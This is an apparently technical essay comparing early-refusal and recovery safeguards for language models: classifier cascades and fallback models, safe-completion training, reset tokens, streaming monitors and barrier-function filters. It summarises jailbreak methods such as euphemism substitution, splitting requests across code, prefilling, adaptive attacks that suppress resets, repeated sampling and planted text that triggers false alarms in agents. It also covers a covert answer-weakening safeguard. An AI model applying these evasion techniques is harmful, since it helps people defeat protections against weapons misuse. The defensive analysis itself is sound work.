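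Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop. The rebuilt version of the 2025 design in the first row refused only 0.073% of queries, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The cascade without a probe refused even fewer queries, so the probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces computation.

The 0.05% figure includes correct refusals, so the share of harmless queries refused could be lower. It is also an average over all users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A lab manager who asks about unstable chemicals every day could get far more false alarms than someone who uses the model to edit letters.

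### How well the production system withstood attack

The attackers could earn rewards of up to $35,000 for finding one strategy that made the model answer eight questions about weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Attacks on the older design showed why the second classifier needs access to the prompt. In one attack, the user told the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so the response looked harmless on its own. In another, the user scattered a question across pieces of computer code and had the model reassemble it. Two attacks of this kind also lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

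Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no strategy that worked on all eight questions. The result is encouraging, but one vulnerability is too few to show how much safer the system has become. At the rate for the rebuilt 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none would still be 12%. Expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal strategies against the cascade without a probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

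Even more false alarms are acceptable from a monitor if they don't affect the user. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation after it responds and assign a priority for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. If each one led to a refusal, there would be 20 times as many wrongful refusals as in the early-refusal example, but here they only add to the reviewers' queue. However, the assessment comes too late to stop the response.

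### Letting another model answer

A false alarm also does less harm if another model answers the request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning that an answer from a less capable model was far better than a refusal. The table shows the current arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

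| Topic of the flagged request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Development of frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No classifier for this topic |
| Extraction of the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

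The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one without typing anything sensitive. In Claude's apps, a notice explains the switch to another model, and a label on the response shows which model wrote it. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or sends it to a less capable model.

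Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. Without it, a blocked request returns a refusal as a successful response, and Anthropic warns that monitoring software that counts only errors will miss them. It also advises developers to configure the fallback separately for subagents, since a model call made inside a tool doesn't inherit the setting.

What the user pays depends on when the block happens:

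- Before any output, Anthropic charges for requests blocked over biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction. It measures few false alarms in these categories and wants to make large-scale attacks on its safeguards more expensive. Other blocks at this stage are free.
- After output has begun, it charges for the prompt and the text already written.
- If a second model answers, it charges for that answer separately. In most cases, a credit covers the extra cost of loading the conversation into the second model's cache.

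A charge for a false alarm is trivial for a short question, but for an agent with a 200,000-token prompt it could be $2 at Fable 5.1's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, or less if the prompt is already cached.

The earlier break-even condition also applies to fallback if $q$ is redefined as the value of the second model's answer relative to the first's. If fallback answers are worth 90% as much on average, 5,000 false alarms do as much damage as losing 500 answers entirely. This relative value will vary greatly by task. Most users would notice little difference in an explanation of photosynthesis, but a researcher designing a molecule might find the weaker model useless.

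One alarm can also affect several answers, because for about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the second model. This avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again. But if the alarm was false and the user asks ten more questions, the weaker second model may answer all eleven. Builders should therefore count affected answers as well as alarms.

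### Rates per request and per session

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Because a session can contain many requests and some alarms are correct, this figure is neither the share of requests blocked nor the share of harmless requests that set off false alarms.

Even a low alarm rate per request adds up over a session. If alarms were independent, a 5% rate per session would correspond to about 0.26% per request in 20-request sessions, or 0.05% in 100-request sessions. Real alarms cluster, because a user who works in cybersecurity may trigger them repeatedly while most users never do. The session rate alone therefore doesn't determine how many requests the safeguards affected.

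SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner who described the figure as a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but who had seen many more false alarms when testing legitimate security prompts, including some that mentioned CVEs (catalogue numbers for publicly known software flaws). Both can be true because security prompts are a small part of Fable's overall traffic.

### The dispute over hidden limits

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that weakened Claude's answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests related to frontier AI development. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

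That is 300 requests in a million, fewer than the 500 refusals in the earlier example, but the reaction was much stronger. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Critics also worried that researchers would be unable to test the model reliably, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

The cost model helps explain the reaction. $L$ is much larger for a weakened answer than for a refusal, because the user may trust the answer and build on it instead of rephrasing the question or trying another model. Weakened answers also harm users whose requests weren't affected, because anyone doing related work has reason to doubt every answer.

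Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. According to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, and Anthropic had expected very few false positives. After the change, the company warned users that they might see more.

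The argument about probing is reasonable, since every visible refusal gives an attacker information. But a hidden safeguard's false alarms are also hard to find, because the affected users don't know they have anything to report. Anthropic would have had to rely mostly on its own tests to check whether the false-positive rate was low.

### Narrowing a broad safeguard

The visible safeguards were very broad at first. Understanding AI found that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries so it could release the model for other uses while it improved the classifier. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

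In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained it. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now help users with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. The new boundary kept a safety margin, so the classifier would still flag some requests that were very likely harmless.

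The next month, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of this reduction came from a rule change that allowed Fable to look for software vulnerabilities. Allowing requests that were previously blocked on purpose reduces interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate. To measure whether accuracy improved, a builder would have to compare the system before and after the change on the same requests, under the same rules.

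Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic attributed this to a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

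Safe-completion training avoids many of these costs because it needs no restart and no second model. After an initial round of fine-tuning, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning and gave each response $i$ the reward

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i,$$

where $h_i$ measures helpfulness and $s_i$ measures safety, both from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score also credits responses that explain a refusal well or suggest a safe alternative.

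The table applies this reward to the question about unstable chemicals, with made-up scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare apology | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Storage advice with no details about triggering an explosion | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Full answer, including how to trigger an explosion | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Storage advice with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

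The storage advice gets a much higher reward than either an apology or a dangerous answer. But the borderline answer gets a slightly higher reward than the fully safe one, because multiplying the scores lets extra helpfulness make up for a small loss of safety. A developer who wants a strict limit could give no reward to any response below a minimum safety score.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times per prompt. Safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. It also raised helpfulness, which they scored from 1 to 4 for safe responses only.

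The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point, came on malicious prompts. Better explanations of refusals could account for much of this gain, because a bare refusal scores 1 on this scale and a response that adds safety education scores 2. The gain therefore doesn't mean that the model helped malicious users carry out their plans. The smaller improvements on benign and dual-use prompts are better evidence of the benefit to legitimate users.

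They also compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with o3, which was trained to either comply or refuse. GPT-5's rate of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Its unsafe responses were also usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model, so the controlled experiment is better evidence of the training method's effect.

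Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's content policy, gave similar results on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison | Training | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Comply or refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Comply or refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

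Later work shows that offering alternatives can carry its own risk. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) encourages safe alternatives without retraining the model. If the model's activations after reading the prompt point towards refusal, ALTSTEER steers the response first towards a refusal and then increasingly towards a constructive alternative.

Steering raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to harmful requests that contained a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. But the share of alternatives that leaked harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the model also offered many more alternatives, unsafe ones went from about 2% of these responses to about 13%. Qwen2.5 7B already gave safe alternatives 84.3% of the time, and steering lowered this slightly to 83.1%. Steering had little effect on responses to harmless requests. It therefore suits models that usually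 refuse without offering an alternative, provided that a separate check removes unsafe alternatives.

### Holding text back or showing it at once

A builder who monitors a response as the model writes it has to choose between delaying the text and possibly having to retract it.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second. If the software always holds back the latest 60 tokens, every user waits an extra 1.2 seconds for the first word. After that, the text appears at normal speed as long as the monitor keeps up. Restarting after 60 tokens also adds about 1.2 seconds, but only for the 0.5% of users who get a false alarm. Over a million harmless requests, the buffer adds about 333 hours of waiting, while the restarts add less than two hours.

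Early refusal needs no buffer, but if the model waits for a prompt check that takes a tenth of a second, the total delay over a million requests is about 28 hours. The wait is longer when a classifier blocks a request before any output and a second model takes over. According to Anthropic, the first word then arrives only after the declined attempt has finished and the second model has started.

Showing text as it is generated avoids the buffer's delay, but retracting it later gives little protection against someone who wants the harmful text, because a simple program can save each word as it arrives. Retraction may be acceptable for an insult, but not for instructions that would help someone build a weapon.

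On streaming connections, Anthropic's fallback keeps the partial text, and the second model continues from it. The reader loses nothing if the alarm was false, but if it was correct, any harmful text that arrived before the alarm stays on the screen unless the application removes it.

A builder could also hold text back only when it looks risky. A probe that needs little compute would score every response, and when the score rose, the software would pause the display until a stronger classifier had checked the text. If 5.5% of responses were paused, which is the escalation rate in Anthropic's two-stage system, and each pause lasted 1.2 seconds, a million requests would add about 18 hours of waiting, compared with 333 hours if every response were paused. This works only if the probe's score rises before the harmful words appear. Builders would need to test that on their own traffic and keep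 a small permanent buffer if the score often rises too late.

With agents, the software has to hold back risky tool calls instead of text. A short delay matters less when the user isn't watching every step, but the extra computation can add up. In the customer-service tests, a planner and verifier at least doubled the number of tokens.

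## Testing both strategies against deliberate attack

People who want harmful output can study a safeguard, write requests that get around it and try again after each failure. A safeguard that blocks a fixed list of harmful prompts may do much worse against these attackers.

### What each strategy exposes

Early refusal gives an attacker only one decision to overcome, and nothing else stops the full answer once a request gets through. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, found this weakness in the first version of their defence, in which a classifier scored each request and the software protected only the requests it flagged. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. They then removed the classifier and protected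 every request.

High accuracy on ordinary prompts doesn't help much if an attacker can target the classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe that scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 93% of the time. When they attacked the model with prompts chosen to keep the probe's score low, the probe blocked none of them.

With recovery, the attacker also has to prevent a reaction at every later step. If a monitor had a 2% chance of catching a harmful answer at each token, and the chances were independent, a 200-token answer would go undetected only 1.8% of the time. In practice, a disguise that works at one token will probably work at the next, so the chances aren't independent.

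Recovery also has weaknesses that early refusal lacks. The user may see harmful text before the safeguard reacts, an attacker may deliberately trigger the safeguard to disrupt someone else's work, and the second response may be harmful too.

### Attacks on the reset token

Zhang and colleagues attacked their reset-token models in four ways. They assumed the attacker had the model's weights and knew about the reset token, but could not put the token in a prompt or change its probability directly. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B and for a baseline trained on the same data without resets.

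| Attack | Success against baseline | Success with backtracking | Responses with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Optimised string of characters | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Automatically rewritten jailbreaks | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Optimised string, adapted to backtracking | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

The last row, which shows the adapted attack, matters more to a builder than the prefilling result, even though the prefilling result looks best. Backtracking training teaches a model to reset after an unsafe opening. Prefilling supplies that opening and does nothing to prevent the reset. The adapted attack searches for a prompt that produces the harmful answer and also makes a reset unlikely at every position. It still worked on about one prompt in five.

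Adapting the attack cut resets from 69.0% to 36.5%, so it did suppress many of them. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that resets are hard to suppress, because the adapted attack did about as well as the ordinary one. But at least 42.5% of the responses were safe without any reset, so the search often failed to produce a harmful answer. An attacker with more than the hour of computing they allowed per prompt might both suppress the resets and get harmful answers.

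Rewritten jailbreaks were the most successful attack on the backtracking model, although they were not designed to target backtracking. They succeeded 37.0% of the time, but only 15.5% of the responses lacked a reset, so in at least 21.5% of cases the model reset and then wrote a second harmful answer. Second attempts had almost always been safe on ordinary harmful prompts. A developer could return a fixed refusal after every reset, which would have limited this attack's success rate to 15.5%, but users whose harmless requests set off a reset would then get no answer.

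The same attack succeeded 60.0% of the time against Gemma-2-2B, but for a different reason. The model reset in only 23.5% of responses, so the main problem was detection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these long prompts work because they look nothing like the training examples. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that in reasoning models, recovery learned from a fixed set of mistakes fails under unfamiliar attacks.

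Later results are better. Sel, Keshava and colleagues ran the adapted attack on their models, which delete a chosen number of tokens. It succeeded 4.7% of the time on one set of prompts and 4.3% on another, exactly as often as the ordinary attack. Against an instruction-tuned model without backtracking, the ordinary attack succeeded 65.6% and 36.5% of the time. The result is more impressive because the training included no attacks of this kind. However, we can't tell from these figures whether adapting the attack made no difference because the defence is robust or because the adapted search is too weak.

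### Asking again

The simplest attack is to repeat the request. When Zhang and colleagues sampled one response per prompt with ordinary randomness, 14.4% of the baseline Llama's responses were unsafe, compared with 2.8% with backtracking. If every attempt carried the same independent risk, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe response after ten tries would be

$$1-(1-0.144)^{10} = 79\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.028)^{10} = 25\%.$$

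The observed figures were 66% and 16%, probably because the risk is concentrated in certain prompts. A prompt that produces five unsafe responses in ten tries counts only once. The table shows a simple pattern that would produce these figures, in which some prompts are vulnerable and the rest carry no risk.

| Model | Vulnerable prompts | Risk per attempt on those prompts | Unsafe after one try | Unsafe after ten tries |
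|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 19.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Backtracking | 21% | 13.3% | 2.8% | 16% |

In this pattern, backtracking helps mainly by making fewer prompts vulnerable, though other patterns would fit too. The prompts that stay vulnerable are still easy to exploit, since an attacker given ten tries at one of them would succeed 76% of the time.

Another of their results supports this explanation. They sampled two answers per prompt from the baseline and kept the safer one. If the attempts were independent, both Llama answers would be unsafe for only 2.1% of prompts. The actual rate was higher than the backtracking model's 2.8% unsafe rate with a single answer.

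Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the variation between prompts with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over probabilities with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\theta$ is a prompt's risk per attempt, the share of prompts that an attacker has broken after $N$ attempts is

$$P_N = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

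where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Fitting this to Zhang and colleagues' figures gives an $\alpha$ of about 1.4 for the baseline and 0.17 for backtracking. After 100 attempts, it predicts success on about 97% and 39% of prompts. These are rough extrapolations, because two measurements per model are just enough to set the two parameters and leave nothing to check the fit. In Feng and colleagues' own tests, 100 attempts per request were enough to predict the success rate after 1,000 to within 1.7 percentage points on average.

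Repeated attempts can also change which defence looks best. Bayoumi and colleagues compared defences on two models. They first used one fixed prompt per harmful request, then let another language model write up to ten prompts and read each reply. The combined defence in the last row adds both kinds of protective instruction, then has the model review its answer in a fresh context before the user sees it.

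| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| User's message marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Both, plus a check of the answer | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the two single defences look equally good against fixed prompts, but an attacker with ten attempts defeats one almost twice as often as the other. Seeing the model's replies helped the attacker only a little. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, an attacker that saw the replies defeated the combined defence on 48, compared with 41 for one that didn't. Making refusals less informative would therefore probably not improve the defence much.

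The answer check is a late refusal, not recovery, but it shows that checking what the model has written helps. Against fixed prompts, it cut the attack success rate on Qwen from 18.3% to 9.7%. It caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. The protective instructions, or the models' own caution, caused the rest.

### Harmful text that the user has already seen

Zhang and colleagues calculated their success rates only from the text that the software finally returns, so the rates exclude any harmful text that an application displayed before the reset.

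*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) offers a useful measure of this, called exposure, which is the number of harmful frames that a viewer has seen before the guard acts. The same idea works for text. If the first harmful token is number $\nu$, the model stops after token $\tau$, and the software holds back the latest $b$ tokens, the exposure is at most

$$E = \max(0,\ \tau - b - \nu + 1).$$

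Suppose harmful text begins at token 230, the alarm comes at token 300, and the buffer holds back the last 40 tokens. The user has seen 260 tokens, up to 31 of them harmful. This count weights all tokens equally, but an attacker may need only one quantity or ingredient, so people should also judge whether the released text is useful on its own.

A safeguard usually has some time to act before a response becomes harmful. In *Kelp* (2025), a language model marked the first harmful word in each of a set of responses, and only 1.25% of these words fell within the first ten positions. But a model left to correct itself may react too late. Bach and colleagues prefilled harmful openings into the responses of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Of the 145 responses in which the model reasoned explicitly about safety, 136 were still harmful, typically because the reasoning came after the harmful content.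 A grader who read only the end of such a response might wrongly count it as a recovery.

### Setting off the safeguard on purpose

An attacker may want to deny service to others rather than obtain harmful text. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can exploit false alarms to block legitimate users' requests, either with adversarial prompts or by tampering with fine-tuning data.

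A needless restart usually harms the victim less than a refusal, but the operator pays for the extra computation. The danger is greater for agents because their recovery policies act on the world. An attacker who can trigger an alarm by planting text in a web page might make a travel-booking agent cancel bookings the user wanted. The builder should therefore require strong evidence before the agent undoes completed work, and pause the agent while a second monitor checks the alarm.

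### Disturbing a response midway

An attacker who controls part of the model's output can also interfere after a safe start, as Lyu and colleagues did by placing harmful passages inside refusals. This can undo the model's correct initial decision.

Lyu and colleagues inserted harmful passages at random positions in the model's responses, picked the most damaging insertion and trained the model to return to its refusal. This training made the model more resistant to such insertions and kept it competitive against prefilling and several common jailbreaks.

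Sel, Keshava and colleagues tested a similar attack, which adds harmful material after a harmless beginning. It succeeded on 68% to 81% of requests to instruction-tuned models, but on only 3% to 7% of requests to models with backtracking. As with prefilling, though, the test closely matched the models' training.

### A fair test

A fair comparison of early refusal and recovery would meet five conditions:

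1. Both versions start from the same base model and get the same amount of safety training. The early-refusal version should be a strong one. Zhang and colleagues' baseline had little safety training and lost to every attack more than half the time, so their results don't show how recovery compares with the best refusal training.
2. The attacker knows the defence, and the final version faces new attacks. The tester tries several kinds of attack and reports the worst result. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a guard model let through 3% of attacks of one kind but 19% of another. For agents, results should also be separate for each type of risk. When *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) repeated its attacks against a finished guard, the guard cut successful privacy attacks from 43.3% to 8.3%, but attacks on the integrity of the agent's specifications only from 53.3% to 43.3%.
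3. The attacker gets repeated attempts, with the same budget against both versions. Results should cover 1, 10 and 100 attempts, or show risk against the attacker's computing effort, as *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) does.
4. Harmful partial output counts as disclosure, even if the safeguard later deletes it. People mark where the harm begins, as they did for 300 responses in *NExT-Guard*. Two of the monitors tested there tended to stop responses before anything harmful had appeared. That keeps exposure low, but it may mean that they react to sensitive words, so they need testing on harmless responses with the same vocabulary.
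5. The tester measures false alarms on the complete system and adjusts both versions to the same rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from separate tests that their seven combined safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the real figure was 83%.

For agents, the fifth condition should include completed tasks, because an agent that can't complete its first step may look safe in a test that counts only harmful actions. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested agents with training meant to resist planted instructions. Task completion ranged from 50.5% to 86.6% without the training and fell to between 1.0% and 80.4% with it. The trained agents still let through 62% to 73% of attacks.

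The tester should score every attack twice, once on the final response and once on everything the user could have seen. If recovery does better than early refusal on the first score but worse on the second, the builder can try a longer buffer before giving up on recovery. If recovery does worse on both, the reset or alarm rate shows whether the safeguard missed the harmful text or the second response failed.

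## What can be verified about each strategy

A builder can offer three kinds of assurance about a safeguard. A mathematical proof can show that a model of the system never fails, but the result applies to the real system only as far as the model matches it. A statistical bound uses test results to put an upper limit on the system's failure rate for cases like those tested. Exact enforcement uses ordinary software to check each tool call against a written rule before it runs and block any call that would break the rule.

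### The invariance argument

Proofs about recovery mostly reuse the reasoning behind safety filters in robotics, which rests on three premises:

1. The system starts in the safe set.
2. From every state in the safe set, some action keeps the system inside it.
3. The filter switches to such an action before the system would leave.

If all three hold, the system never reaches a failure.

For text, each premise needs checking. The starting condition fails if an attacker has prefilled the response with harmful text, or if an agent takes over a shopping cart that it can no longer correct. A chat system that holds text back can always stop, but a filter that has to pick another word, or an agent halfway through a money transfer, may have no safe option. Timely switching is the hardest premise to establish, because the monitor is usually a learned classifier and would have to be right about every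 partial response the model could write.

Pandya and colleagues apply the argument to agents, defining a safe set over the agent's internal picture of the world. One picture can fit several real situations, and a strict guarantee would need all of them to be safe. For simplicity, they treat the picture as a single estimate. Their equation also averages the safety value over possible next states. If an action leads to a value of +1 nine times in ten and −5 otherwise, the average is +0.4, so the filter would allow an action with a 10% chance of unavoidable failure. ReGuard only approximates this value by reinforcement learning, so the evidence for ReGuard comes from tests.

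### A proof about a sentiment score

The invariance argument is easiest to follow in CBF-LLM, which Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, proposed as a control barrier function for text. A classifier gives the text so far, $x$, a score $h(x)$ that is positive when the text is acceptable. The filter allows a next token $t$ only if

$$h(x \oplus t) \ge \gamma\, h(x),$$

where $x \oplus t$ is the text with the token added and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.8, the next score must be at least 0.4. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. After $k$ tokens the score is at least $\gamma^k h(x_0)$, so text that starts with a positive score never gets a negative one.

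The proof assumes that an allowed token always exists. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) tests a version that searches the vocabulary until it finds 30 allowed tokens, but the algorithm doesn't specify what to do if there are fewer. At $\gamma = 1$, where the score is never allowed to fall, this version rejected about 10,500 candidates for each 30-token continuation.

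The filter was tested on Llama 3 8B with 50 Reddit openings that the model would otherwise have continued in a neutral or negative tone. By construction, the filtered text kept a positive score from the sentiment classifier. A separate language model rated the texts' positivity at 0.24 on average without the filter and only 0.35 to 0.39 with it, for values of $\gamma$ up to 0.8. The average reached 0.66 at $\gamma = 1$, but one of those texts ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa".

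Like other monitors trained on complete texts, the classifier could misjudge fragments, for example by rejecting a sentence that begins with an insult but ends with a compliment. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore tried checking several tokens at a time, which produced more natural text but took longer. None of these experiments included harmful requests.

### BarrierSteer

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply the same idea to the model's activations. Their method, BarrierSteer, works as follows:

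1. Run the model on safe and unsafe responses and record its activations, $z$, at layer 20 for every token. Each token gets the label of the whole response.
2. Train four small networks to give positive values to safe activations. For unsafe activations, at least one network should give a negative value.
3. Combine the networks into a single barrier, $B(z)$, that is never higher than the lowest of their values.
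4. During generation, leave the activations alone if every network's value is zero or positive. Otherwise, replace the latest change in the activations with the closest change, $u$, that satisfies

$$\nabla B(z_t)^{\top} u + \alpha B(z_t) \ge 0.$$

The gradient $\nabla B$ points in the direction that raises the barrier fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A formula gives the correction directly, so steering a token takes only 2.4 milliseconds.

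Tran and colleagues prove that this update preserves the barrier condition inside the learned safe set. Outside the set, it shrinks the violation to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its previous value. The proof assumes that the barrier is smooth and that a simple linear model describes how the activations change over one step.

BarrierSteer intervenes only after the activations have left the learned safe set, so the result about shrinking violations is the one that applies in practice. At the default $\alpha$ of 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is 1% per step, and halving a violation at that rate would take 69 steps. Even this reduction doesn't carry over from token to token, because in a standard transformer a change at layer 20 affects the next token's layer-20 activations only through the token the model picks. The theorem therefore gives a reason for the direction of each correction, but doesn't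 show that the response returns to safety.

The training labels further weaken the link to harm because the method labels a response's harmless opening unsafe even if the response only turns dangerous in its last sentence.

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on 320 harmful behaviours and tested them on 80 others. The fixed attacks in the table came from nine methods that also supplied training data. The adaptive attack searched for prompts that worked against the defended model. The last column shows refusals of harmless XSTest questions.

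| Model | Fixed attacks, before and after | Adaptive attack, before and after | Harmless questions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5%, 0.0% | 70%, 53% | 28.0%, 32.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2%, 0.8% | 74%, 19.6% | 20.4%, 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1%, 1.3% | 72%, 1.6% | 41.6%, 43.4% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9%, 0.7% | 62%, 24.8% | 27.6%, 29.4% |

The theorem applies equally to all four models, but adaptive attacks succeeded between 1.6% and 53% of the time depending on the model, so a builder can't use the theorem to determine which of them is safe to release. Tran and colleagues say that the method preserves the models' abilities, but Qwen2's score on a maths test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen2 to 2.7%, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless questions to 76.9%.

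According to its paper, BarrierSteer does not provide a worst-case safety guarantee. Activations that look safe at layer 20 can still lead to unsafe text after later layers process them.

### The Barrier Lyapunov filter

A system can satisfy a barrier condition and still be so close to failure that a small error would make it fail. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, designed a filter that keeps the system a set distance from failure.

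They built on *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025), which treats a model's layers as moments in time and its tokens as points moving through a space. A controller steers the first token from layer to layer, and attention carries the effect to the last token, which determines the next word. A classifier gives the last token a toxicity score $s$, and the barrier is $h = \gamma - s$, where $\gamma$ is now the highest acceptable score.

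Silvestre and colleagues prove that steering the first token is enough to keep $h$ from going negative, provided that the classifier's score can always change in some direction. They do not design the controller. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) summarises the result as holding for almost every choice of model weights. Singh and colleagues point out that the weights for which the result fails can differ from one state to another, so a builder still has to check a particular model over all the states it might visit.

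Their own filter adds a margin, $\varepsilon$, and a penalty that becomes infinite as $h$ falls towards it:

$$V(h) = \log\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}.$$

With a margin of 0.1, the penalty is 0.41 at $h = 0.3$, 1.10 at 0.15 and 2.40 at 0.11. The filter then requires

$$\dot V \le -\beta\,\big[V(h) - V(h_c)\big],$$

where $h_c$ is a target distance above the margin and $\beta$ sets the speed of recovery. Whenever $h$ is below the target, the penalty must be falling. The filter turns this requirement into a limit on how it may steer the first token, and picks the permitted steering closest to the original plan. Singh and colleagues prove that $h$ then never falls below its starting value or $h_c$, whichever is lower.

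The proof needs several conditions:

- The score changes smoothly, and steering the first token can always affect it.
- The system starts above the margin and isn't approaching it too fast.
- The controller acts continuously and with unlimited strength.
- The system stays in the region where someone has verified these properties.

The model of the system doesn't include the separate layers or random word selection of real language models. Each new word also starts another pass through the layers, so the starting condition has to hold every time. Singh and colleagues don't say what to do with a prompt that doesn't meet this condition.

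Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy transformer with two tokens moving around a circle. In 150 trials, the toxicity score never crossed its limit, but 1.3% of the trials breached the margin, which the theorem rules out. This was probably because the software updated the steering at intervals instead of continuously. The median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter, but the new filter's steering was about 56 times as strong. When an adversary disturbed the steering, 18% of trials crossed the limit at one disturbance level, compared with 55% for the ordinary filter. The researchers make no safety claim for deployed models.

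### From a score to harm

These proofs concern the set of texts or activations that a classifier accepts. They would establish safety only if that set contained nothing harmful, which is hard to confirm because a language model can write far more texts than anyone can label.

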